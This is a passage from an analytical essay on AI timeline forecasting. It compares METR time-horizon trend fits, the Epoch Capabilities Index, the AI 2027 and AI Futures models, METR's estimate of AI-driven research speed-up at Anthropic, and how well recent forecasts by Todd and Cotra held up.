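Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would fit the earlier trend poorly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted all four curves to the full data, their scores were even closer, within about 3 points. But including the older AIs created a kink in 2024 that no smooth curve fits well.

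Moss thought a line with a break would look better than a plain line, but did not fit one because the models take a long time to run. The four curves therefore leave out what may be the most natural reading of the data. A line with a break would give much the same dates as the linear curve unless the trend broke again, in which case the dates would be quite different.

A second dispute was over Moss's claim that METR's time horizons at 80% success are ten times too long. The claim assumes that METR's horizons describe a task of average difficulty for its length. The success rate on a randomly chosen task is lower, because unusually hard tasks lower it more than unusually easy ones raise it. Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, including the hard ones. For an AI that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes on an average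 task and 5 minutes on a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian version and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had overestimated how much difficulty varies, by including tasks whose human times were only researchers' guesses, because errors in those guesses look like differences in difficulty. Moss accepted that METR's horizons do not describe an average task, but doubted that they describe a random one.

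One careful Bayesian model puts the 80% horizon well below METR's estimate and another puts it above, so its level is evidently very uncertain. The dates are less sensitive. In Moss's model, requiring 80% success on a random task instead of an average one delays the 125-year horizon by about 20 months on the linear curve and 10 months on the quadratic.

### Shocks that accumulate

All four curves are fixed functions of time. The departures *v*ᵢ are independent, so even when one AI is far above the curve, the expected ability of the next is on the curve. This is the trend-stationary model again, with four possible trends.

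The alternative is to let ability follow a random walk with drift. The linear curve grows by 0.84 orders of magnitude a year and reaches 125 years about 6.6 years after the last observation. Treating the record as three yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives these 95% intervals for the date:

| Yearly shock, orders of magnitude | 95% interval | Width in years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear curve (Moss) | June 2031 to October 2033 | 2.3 |
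| 0.15 | March 2031 to July 2034 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | April 2030 to December 2037 | 7.7 |

The smaller value is hardly extravagant for a field in which one new training method can change the growth rate.

Accumulating shocks would also make the curve's shape harder to identify. Two good years in a row can produce an upward bend by chance, so the same data would be weaker evidence for a quadratic term. But a given shock moves the date less when growth is fast. By the time the quadratic curve reaches a horizon of 125 years, horizons are doubling about every two months, so a shock that halves the horizon delays the date by two months, compared with four on the linear curve.

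### Unequal steps in difficulty

Moss assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, then checked the residuals and judged the assumption decent. Nguyen and Fithian, who found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, used a flexible rising curve instead. When tested on groups of tasks left out of the fit, it beat the straight line on all 12 of their scoring measures, but much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for today's strongest AIs.

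They also found that an AI's repeated attempts at one task carry less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, as the straight-line model assumes, the AI would pass all of them or fail all of them in about 60% of cases, but it did so in 83%. Some of that agreement comes from tasks that are unusually hard or easy for their length, which Moss's model allows for. But Nguyen and Fithian still needed an extra correlation between attempts after allowing for such tasks, so Moss's intervals are probably a little too narrow for this reason as well.

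For distant milestones, the difficulty of tasks nobody has built yet matters far more. A 125-year horizon is roughly 250,000 working hours, 3.9 orders of magnitude beyond the 30 hours of the longest tasks so far. On the linear curve, closing that gap takes 4.7 years if each tenfold increase in length adds as much difficulty as before, 3.5 years if difficulty rises a quarter less steeply, and 5.8 years if it rises a quarter more steeply. That 2.3-year range is as wide as the linear curve's whole credible interval.

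Time horizons can grow faster because ability is improving faster or because difficulty rises little with task length over some range, so time horizons alone can't separate the two. A forecaster who adopts the quadratic curve may be claiming that progress is faster, or that long tasks are easier than their length suggests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each AI, without using human time. It uses a logistic curve for each benchmark to relate the index to an expected score. Epoch sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

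Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval around the faster trend. It builds the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the scatter of individual AIs around each line. With the data available on 1 September 2026, the interval for 9 November runs from about 164 to 174, with a central value of 168. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. That is almost exactly at the upper limit, and the release came only five months after the last record used in the fit.

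This interval assumes a straight line since a known break and no further breaks. Extending the non-reasoning line to the same day gives about 146, which is 28 points too low, while the interval around that line was about 10 points wide at its end. A forecaster who missed the break would therefore have been wrong by far more than the interval allowed.

The date of the break is a choice. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put it in April 2024, using data back to December 2021, and found that growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The choice hardly affects forecasts, because growth after the break is nearly the same with either date.

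Breaks close to the end of the data change the forecast much more. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own use of the index for its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives the slope after three possible breaks. The slope is about 29 or 30 points a year if the break comes at Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, and 67 if it comes at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scored 155 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026. From there, growth of 67 points a year would have reached 206 by November, and growth of 29 would have reached 177. The record in November was 174, so the latest break date gave by far the worst forecast. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic's version of the index uses some internal data, but that difference is too small to explain a miss of more than 30 points.

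Averaging over plausible break dates would widen the interval, but it would account only for uncertainty about past breaks. Future breaks matter more as the forecast lengthens. The earlier break raised the rate from 6 to 14 points a year, a change of 8. Another change of that size, in either direction, halfway through a three-year forecast would move the result by 12 points, more than the full width of the published interval.

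In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry rebuilt the index as a Bayesian model, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new model gives better-justified ranges for each AI's score, and the probability that one AI is more capable than another. For example, the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable is 72% against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% against Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of AIs stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

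The new version has a weakness in how it treats perfect scores, which Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite ability, so the analyst has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. With a slope of one, replacing it with 99% puts an AI 4.6 units above a benchmark's difficulty, and replacing it with 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. The newest AIs are the most likely to get perfect scores and have the most influence on where a forecast starts. Better ranges for today's AIs are useful, but the forecaster still has to choose a curve and decide how likely another break is.

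### Scales without units

Lewis doubts that the slopes of any of these trends measure progress in capability. To say that progress is accelerating, one needs a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, like degrees on a thermometer. He argues that AI capability has no such scale. The index has equal units only under the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Other shapes fit about as well, and without that assumption the index only ranks the AIs.

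Lewis doubts that time horizons in hours measure capability. METR's estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress since the first computers combined. He suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, in which case exponentially growing horizons could reflect steady progress.

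Lewis also questions whether the two measures independently confirm an acceleration in 2024. Benchmarks released since then separate AIs about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Similarly, the longer tasks in METR's suite probably separate AIs more sharply than the very short ones. Constant progress would then appear to speed up on both measures at about the same time. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would produce the same pattern.

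One of the four measures in Epoch AI's April analysis, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Lewis notes that WeirdML discriminates less sharply, which fits his account. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers had not trained AIs for the benchmark's unusual conditions of only five attempts and no outside tools. Either explanation could be right, so a forecaster who treats the 2024 break as certain is overconfident.

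Even if Lewis is right, forecasters still have much of what they need. He accepts that the measures can rank AIs, and that people can roughly rank the gaps between things, even without units. For broader questions he prefers concrete indicators such as revenue, employment and security incidents, which have units. Changing the scale also doesn't change dates. If an AI passes a given level in 2030, it passes the equivalent level in 2030 on any scale that keeps AIs in the same order.

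A forecast of when METR will measure a one-month horizon still has a clear meaning, but the past trend is a weak guide to it. The trend is straight on a logarithmic chart and would be curved on another scale, so its straightness is little reason to expect the same shape to continue. A forecaster who accepts this should put substantial weight on more than one curve, and the interval will then be closer to the mixture's five years than to the linear curve's two.

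## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

In all four of Moss's curves, progress depends only on the date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds models in which AI also speeds up the research that produces better AI. Its first timeline model accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the group had found no good scenarios that plausibly played events all the way through. None of the authors thought 2027 was the median year, but they argued that it was realistic, partly on the basis of the timeline model.

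### How the 2025 model produced its dates

AI 2027's timelines model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One method extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons, measured at 80% success. The other, which the authors preferred, started from benchmark results and estimated the gaps that would remain between AIs that did well on the benchmarks and a superhuman coder.

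In the time-horizon method, each simulated run drew its parameters from lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The central doubling time was 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland's central estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks. Each forecaster gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to superexponential growth, in which every doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The program added a few months for the AI to become cheap enough, then shortened the total to account for AI speeding up research along the way. The runs produced distributions of dates with medians in 2027 and 2028.

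If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take

*T*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.9, this cannot exceed 10*T*, however large *n* is. At the central doubling time, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how long it takes to get from the model's starting horizon of 15 minutes to each of the two requirements, before adjusting for cost or faster research.

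| Each doubling is shorter by | Six-week horizon | Ten-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% (the model's value) | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference delays the date by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by only 8 months on the model's superexponential curve.

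### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the method and its code in 2025 and found the superexponential curve the weakest part. AI 2027 uses one of many possible accelerating curves without giving an equation or much evidence for it. The curve reaches infinity before 2030, so taken literally it gives a negative and partly imaginary time horizon for that year. A Reddit user tested the model by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though its median moved to 2035.

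titotal also objected that the model left out uncertainty where the results were most sensitive to it. The 10% figure was the same in every superexponential run, although the table shows that a value of 5% would delay the ten-year horizon by 14 months and a value of 15% would bring it forward by 9. The starting horizon was fixed too, despite the wide error bars on METR's measurements.

AI 2027 gave several reasons for expecting superexponential growth. One was that horizons had recently been growing faster, but titotal replied that a temporary bump, a switch to a faster exponential, or many other accelerating curves would look the same. Another was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this for language models because they learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects. AI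 2027 also cited the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. titotal showed that the shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, so correcting for it would lower the growth rate.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He disagreed on method but accepted some points and agreed to remove the argument about release delays. An updated model in June 2025 let the 10% figure vary between runs. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

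The AI Futures Model still defends superexponential growth by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the trend must eventually bend upward. The argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't establish when or how sharply the trend will bend, and the forecast date depends on both.

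### One parameter and twenty-two years

In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the growth of effective compute. In the simulation, software improves faster as AI takes over coding and then develops research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments well. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can also replace the human researchers.

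The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The authors say improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. They describe many of the parameter values as intuitive guesses.

The original version converted effective compute into a time horizon and declared coding automated when the horizon was long enough. One parameter set how much harder, or easier, each doubling of the horizon was than the last. A simplified calculation shows why it matters so much. Suppose that the 80% horizon was 42 minutes in November 2025, that the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three years:

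| Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Date of a three-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% less | January 2028 |
| 10% less | April 2029 |
| The same | November 2031 |
| 5% more | January 2034 |
| 10% more | March 2037 |

This assumes that effective compute keeps growing at a constant rate. In the full model, growth can slow as companies run into limits on chips, power and investment, so a path that misses the early dates is delayed further. Changing this parameter alone moves the model's date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2050. Moss found that straight and accelerating curves fit METR's data about equally well, so the data can't determine the parameter's value.

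By August 2026 the authors regarded this as a huge weakness of the time-horizon method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which its authors preferred, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

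The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The waiting time is then

doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1)/(uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one. That requires 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months and give a date of May 2028. His lower bound for current uplift was about 1.04, from a METR study, and an Anthropic staff survey had given 4. Using 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and using 4 moves it to autumn 2027. Current uplift minus one is 75 times larger in the survey estimate than in the lower bound, but the dates are only about two and a half years apart. The uplift method therefore produces a much narrower range than time horizons do, provided the growth is close to exponential.

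### Three authors and three widths

The three authors' forecasts for an Automated Coder in August 2026 had similar early limits and very different late ones:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
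| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

Part of the late tail comes from slowing growth in inputs. If growth in the invented series dropped from 0.6 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year after five years, a requirement 3 orders of magnitude away would take 5 years to reach, and one 6 orders away would take 20. A forecaster who thinks the requirement may be high therefore gets a long tail even without expecting progress to stop.

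The rest depends mainly on how much each author trusts the model. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, so he made his distribution slightly narrower than the model's. He also compared real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. Progress seemed to be at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which pointed to an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and even a 60% pace would give early 2028.

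Lifland shifted his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in 2025, moving the old model's median of December 2028 to 2030, and he thought it had proved right. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because poor judgement or alignment in AI systems might become a bottleneck and slow the growth of uplift.

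The agreement between methods is weaker support than Kokotajlo suggests, because the same person chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The methods also share one simulation of compute and research, so an error in it would move all three dates together. Lifland's and Halstead's wider intervals allow for such an error, though neither forecaster calculated the exact width.

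Kokotajlo's median had also moved quickly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that it went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of the year. He had cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. By August his median was about two years earlier than it had been in December. Lifland's median had moved from mid-2032 to January 2030, and his 90th percentile from 2085 to 2070.

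All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. An interval for the actual date would also have to allow for regulation or a deliberate pause, which would extend the late end further.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The AI Futures Model is one of the few AI timeline models that make predictions anyone can check within months, because it forecasts how much AI is speeding up progress at each date. In November 2026 METR published an estimate of that speedup for Anthropic, after eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff.

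Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which growth had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The earlier rate was already fast, since Epoch AI dates the acceleration that came with reasoning models to around the start of that year and a half.

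METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (80% of a doubling on a log scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 at less than 4%. The new figure was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though in August the same group had judged that actual progress was behind it.

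### Keeping only the paths that match

To update their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues left all the model's parameter distributions unchanged and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for reaching a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027.

Filtering is a simple form of Bayesian updating. It keeps parameter values in proportion to how often they lead to the observed speed-up. On the median remaining path, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. Halstead had noted some independent support for this in August, when early results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

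The result still depends heavily on the model. Suppose the invented series grew by 1.2 orders of magnitude next year instead of 0.6, a surprise of about two standard deviations. Filtering a random walk with drift would raise expected growth in later years only to 0.65, because it would treat nearly all of the surprise as a one-off shock. In the AI Futures Model, a fast year results from automation, which makes further automation easier, so the surviving paths keep accelerating.

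Filtering on an unlikely value also leaves few paths. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 400 would reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The parameters in those runs come from the tails of the original distributions, and a forecaster choosing a median and a rough range has little reason to get the tails exactly right. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because paths matching both figures were accelerating less sharply than most of those matching only the November figure.

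They compared the filtered model with several simpler extrapolations. A straight-line extension of recent growth in research taste gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027, and its staff's estimates of their own uplift gave mid-2028. None of these extrapolations allows for further acceleration from automation. All the authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

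### Growth that feeds on itself

If AI speeds up its own development, its growth rate depends on the level already reached, so the rate is neither constant nor mean-reverting. The same is true in Roodman's model of the world economy, but there the feedback takes centuries to become visible.

Suppose the growth rate of the invented series rises by about 10% with every order of magnitude gained. Starting from 0.6 a year and leaving out shocks, the level after *t* years is

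*y* = −10 ln(1 − 0.06*t*)

After ten years the series has grown by 9.2 orders of magnitude instead of 6, and it is growing by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. It becomes infinite before year 17, so the formula must fail by then. Equal errors in the strength of the feedback have very unequal effects, since ten years of growth comes to 7.1 orders of magnitude if the feedback is 50% weaker and 15.4 if it is 50% stronger.

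Feedback also makes shocks grow, because a higher level leads to faster growth in every later year. In this example, an early shock of 0.3 reaches about 0.75 by year ten. An interval based on a random walk would be too narrow, even if the forecaster knew the exact size of the shocks, and its centre would be too low.

Feedback of this strength would be hard to detect in the past record. If it had operated throughout the twelve observed years, yearly growth would have risen from about 0.35 to 0.6. With yearly noise of 0.3, that trend would be less than one standard error from zero.

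The opposing forces are just as hard to see in past data. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. Experiments also need compute, which AI can't increase just by working faster. Whether growth accelerates without limit or settles at a higher rate depends on the balance between these effects.

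### A narrow interval, a wrong model or an uncertain measurement

The measurement is uncertain enough to explain much of the surprise. METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If 80% of that acceleration, on a log scale, is due to AI, the speed-up from AI is only 1.3. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

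Allowing for measurement error changes the calculation considerably. Suppose Kokotajlo's distribution for the speed-up had a median of 1.2, which is assumed here for illustration, and gave exactly 4% to values above 1.7. Suppose METR's 1.3 to 3 is an 80% interval for the total acceleration, with AI's share fixed at 80%. If both distributions are normal on a log scale, the chance of measuring 1.7 or more was about 14%, not 4%, and the best estimate of the true speed-up after seeing the measurement is about 1.4. Filtering for paths at 1.7 treats the measurement as exact, so it moves the forecast too far and makes it look too certain.

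AI's share of the acceleration is even less certain than the total. Cotra estimates that for AI to double the overall pace, research methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, since growth in training compute supplies part of the progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

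Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts these numbers. The staff figure comes from Slack polls in which people responded with emoji. By his calculation, a company whose researchers worked seven times as fast would rather fire 98% of them than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep using current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

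He also argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

That is a good reason to lower the 1.7. The OpenAI survey is weaker evidence, because it concerns another company and compares current AI with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI at all. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 10 is large enough to dominate the forecast. Putting them into the simple uplift formula in November 2026, with Kokotajlo's other estimates, gives an Automated Coder in May 2029 and April 2027 respectively. (The formula calls for coding uplift, which is probably higher than uplift for research as a whole.)

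METR's estimate is also evidence against the model itself. It suggests that the December 2025 version overcorrected when it moved its dates later, largely by assuming smaller speed-ups before coding was fully automated. Lifland and colleagues examined both the model's parameters and its structure for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. One observation can't show whether the structure or an input is wrong, and Kokotajlo had estimated current coding uplift at 2, far below what Cotra thinks METR's finding requires.

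A narrow interval is the least complete explanation. Kokotajlo's distribution for the speed-up was probably too narrow, given how little anyone knew about current uplift. But Lifland's 43-year interval for the Automated Coder allowed for fast progress no better. Almost 41 of those years came after his median, and his 10th percentile was later than Kokotajlo's. He had widened his forecast to account for unknown problems that would cause delays, but the surprise in November was toward earlier dates.

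The authors then moved most of their probability into a range of little more than a year, mainly because of one report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He notes that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can change the dates dramatically. His response is better supported, given how uncertain the measurement is. Asking Anthropic's researchers OpenAI's question, and publishing how much compute they use for experiments, would narrow the range of dates more than another round of simulations.

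## Eighteen months of AI forecasts checked against outcomes

The speed-up at Anthropic that surprised the AI Futures Project was one of many recent results that came sooner than forecasters expected. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that nearly everyone had expected slower AI progress than occurred. Few of these forecasts came with intervals, so it is harder to tell whether forecasters' intervals were too narrow.

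### What Todd scored

Todd's own forecasts come from two sources. In March 2025 he published an article on whether human-level AI would arrive by 2030, with informal figures for what a continued trend would produce by the end of 2026. He now thinks that about three of those figures were on track and three or four were too slow. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters who answer questions every month. His forecasts there were formal but hurried.

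| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours (about 5 to 9) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | Interval included 5.7% | 5.7% |
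| Annualised AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (all frontier companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

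The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

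Some forecasts were about right. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, but Todd puts the overall pace of events at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

The benchmark misses look larger in percentage points than in time. FrontierMath's 94% is 62 points above Todd's forecast, but the best score had passed 32% by the end of 2025, so his forecast was a little over a year late. The typical forecast for the time horizon was eight months late, and the superforecasters' revenue forecast was at least five months late. Benchmark scores can rise very quickly between about 20% and 80%, so a modest error in timing can put the score far outside an interval given in percentage points.

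### Counting outcomes inside intervals

Todd reports that three of his forecasts fell within his intervals and two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, fell outside because progress was faster than he expected. Of the three he counts as successes, only the share of work tasks has a final answer. The time horizon and revenue questions run to the end of December, and he thinks his revenue forecast may prove too high.

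Three out of five outcomes falling inside their intervals is weak evidence about whether the intervals were the right width. A calibrated forecaster giving 80% intervals would get three or fewer out of five about 26% of the time. With 90% intervals, the chance is 8%. With 50% intervals, three is slightly more than expected.

The typical forecasts in the table are single figures, so they show only whether forecasters were too high or too low. All five were too low, which is evidence of bias, but an interval around any of them might still have contained the outcome.

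### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon with a median of 24 hours and a 60% interval of 15 to 40 hours. Calibrated 60% intervals should miss four times in ten. Cotra later explained that she started from about 5 hours, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, and used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours by the end of 2026. (The exact doubling time of 212 days gives 16.) She then added a few hours in case growth had become faster.

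Her calculation started from the beginning of January, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Correcting this adds more than a month of growth. The choice of trend has a much larger effect:

| Trend | Doubling time | End of 2026, counting from 1 January | End of 2026, counting from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
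| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Cotra's interval includes only the results for the long-run trend. If her forecast was roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she gave about a 17% chance of 43 hours or more and about a 9% chance of 54 hours or more. She writes that she took the trend since 2024 "pretty seriously" and that her median and especially her 80th percentile should have been higher.

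In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then corrected a modelling error and lowered the estimate to about 12. Cotra did not take the exact figure literally, but she had other reasons to revise her forecast. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

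She therefore found it hard to believe that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed the horizon would be more than 100 hours. Starting from 12 hours in early February, the 2025 growth rate gives about 100 hours by the end of December, and even the long-run rate gives 35. Starting from 66 hours, the upper limit of METR's 95% interval, the same rates give about 550 and 190. But starting from the lower limit of 5.3 hours, they give about 44 and 15, so the measurement alone was too uncertain to rule out her January forecast.

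Cotra also suspected that time horizons would stop being a useful measure for very long tasks. A person usually has to debug a program alone, because each step depends on the last, but several people can share a month-long project. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might complete much larger projects by dividing the work among themselves, and measured horizons could rise sharply. She doubted that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months. But the possibility made it very hard to set an upper limit on time horizons for the end of the year.

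### Where her forecast stands

In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured a horizon of 27 hours, slightly above Cotra's original median. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the figure will be about 35 hours by the end of December, still inside her interval. On these numbers, her January forecast was good and her March guess was much too high.

However, the comparison depends on which tasks are used. METR enlarged its task suite two weeks after the January forecast, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by about 11%. The November figures use a newer and harder set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that most of the human times in that set are estimates. It also cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means exactly 40 hours,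 it would match Cotra's 80th percentile.

If the human times were off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62, a range wider than Cotra's interval. METR also warns that its published measurements are not a complete record of the most capable models, so the true frontier may be beyond the longest reported horizon.

The new tasks may produce shorter horizons than the old ones. Extending the 3.6-month doubling time backwards from November implies that the best model in early February had a horizon of roughly 4 to 6 hours, but Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's older tasks. If the new tasks shorten horizons by a factor of two to three, 27 hours on the new tasks corresponds to about 55 to 80 hours on the old ones. Cotra's January forecast would then have been too low, and her March guess could be close. This calculation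 is rough because the 12-hour estimate may have been too high.

I count her January forecast as a provisional success, since the reported figure is inside the interval. But the interval spans only a factor of 2.7, which leaves little room for measurement error on top of uncertainty about progress.

### Too narrow or wrongly centred

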